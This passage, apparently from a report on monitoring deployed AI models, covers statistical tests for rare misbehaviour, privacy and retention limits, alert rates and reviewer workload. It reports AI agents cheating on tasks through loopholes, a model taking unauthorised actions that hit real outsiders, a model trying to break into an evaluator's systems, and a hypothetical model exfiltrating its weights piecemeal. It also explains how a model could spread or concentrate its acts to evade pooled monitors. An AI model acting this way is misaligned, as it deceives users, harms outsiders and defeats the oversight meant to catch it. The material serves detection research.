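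A model can behave differently for different customers even when its weights are the same, because it responds to its input. Suppose 100 customers each have 10,000 transcripts, and careful readers find no misbehaviour in any of them. If the model treats every customer alike, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on its rate of misbehaviour. If it might misbehave for only one customer, only that customer's 10,000 transcripts count, and the bound rises to 300 in a million.

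The same division affects alarms. The table uses the running example's monitor and an overall false-alarm probability of 5%. The last column splits that 5% equally between one test on the whole million and a set of separate tests for each customer.

| Misbehaviour | One test on the whole million | 100 separate tests | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 acts, spread evenly over customers | 43% | 8% | at least 31% |
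| 100 acts, all for one customer | 12% | 90% | at least 87% |

Dividing the data makes an adversary that spreads its acts harder to detect, but if all the data is merged, concentrated acts are harder to detect. Testing both the separate parts and the merged data gives useful protection against either strategy.

The provider can run the test on the whole million without seeing customers' transcripts. If each customer reports only how many transcripts it checked and how many alerts it had, the provider can add up the counts without weakening the test. The provider must still know how often harmless work triggers alerts for each customer, because an error in that rate acts like the monitor bias discussed earlier.

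Privacy rules limit other comparisons. In one study, Google DeepMind ran automatic raters on 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from free users of its AI Studio service, and warned that many of the prompts they flagged were probably false positives. Such a sample can reveal a common problem among free users, but it doesn't cover paying customers, and without account names nobody can look for a cluster of acts in one account.

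**Retention rules** limit how long a company can keep transcripts. To use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 transcripts a day, a running test needed about 38 days to detect a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. Deleting transcripts after 30 days would not stop that test, which needs only a running total, but it would prevent the company from rechecking older transcripts with a better monitor.

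Providers can also restrict which models can process the data. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also increases the risk of correlated errors, because related models may miss the same problems.

### Alert rates and the people who read the alerts

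In 2026 the leading laboratories published some details of their monitoring. Google's safety report, for example, describes monitors for both reasoning and actions, and a dedicated team that responds to what they find. The report calls monitoring of reasoning one of Google's most effective techniques.

Google's 80% fall in alerts is not enough to work out a detection probability. The fall could be from 1,000 a day to 200, or from 10 to 2. A defender also needs the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alert, the share of harmful sessions that do not, and the number of alerts that people read.

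thezvi puts one alert rate at roughly 5%. That is how often Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in biology, cybersecurity and AI development interrupt ordinary queries. These safeguards target users rather than a misbehaving model, and they pass the query to an older model instead of a human reviewer. But the figure shows how costly caution is for a pooled test. If the monitor in the running example alerted on 5% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%, and still on half the harmful ones, the adversary's best number of acts in a pool of 10,000 would rise from 30 to about 71.

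Human reviewers are scarce relative to the number of sessions at a large laboratory. OpenAI had tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. If the total was 30 million, that is about 200,000 a day. At an alert rate of 1%, reviewers would face 2,000 alerts a day. If each could read 50 a day, the company would need 40 people just to read alerts, and more to audit random sessions. It could reduce the work by raising the cut-off, but then acts with lower scores would no longer reach a reviewer. Automatic reviewers are cheaper, though they may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

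### Which AI harms add up?

Cheating on everyday tasks is a clear case of harm that accumulates. The security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents exploit loopholes instead of doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, with several other companies' models above 10%. Gray Swan points out that agents get such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate leads to frequent dishonest acts.

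Pooling works well at these rates. If a model cheated in 0.8% of the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, counting alerts would detect the cheating about 98% of the time. Unsupported claims and minor violations of a task's limits also accumulate, and a developer can reduce them by retraining the model after an alarm.

Some AI harms could occur only once misbehavior reaches a critical total. For example, a model that smuggled its own weights out of a company in small pieces would gain little until it had moved nearly all of them. The sum test would suit this case, as it suits nuclear accounting, if each piece raised a monitor's score in proportion to its size.

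The attack on the software developer needed only one successful run. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 13 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action. Sampling could therefore find the behaviour easily, but running the tests with internet access also exposed outsiders to it.

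In a different AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. That single attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage.
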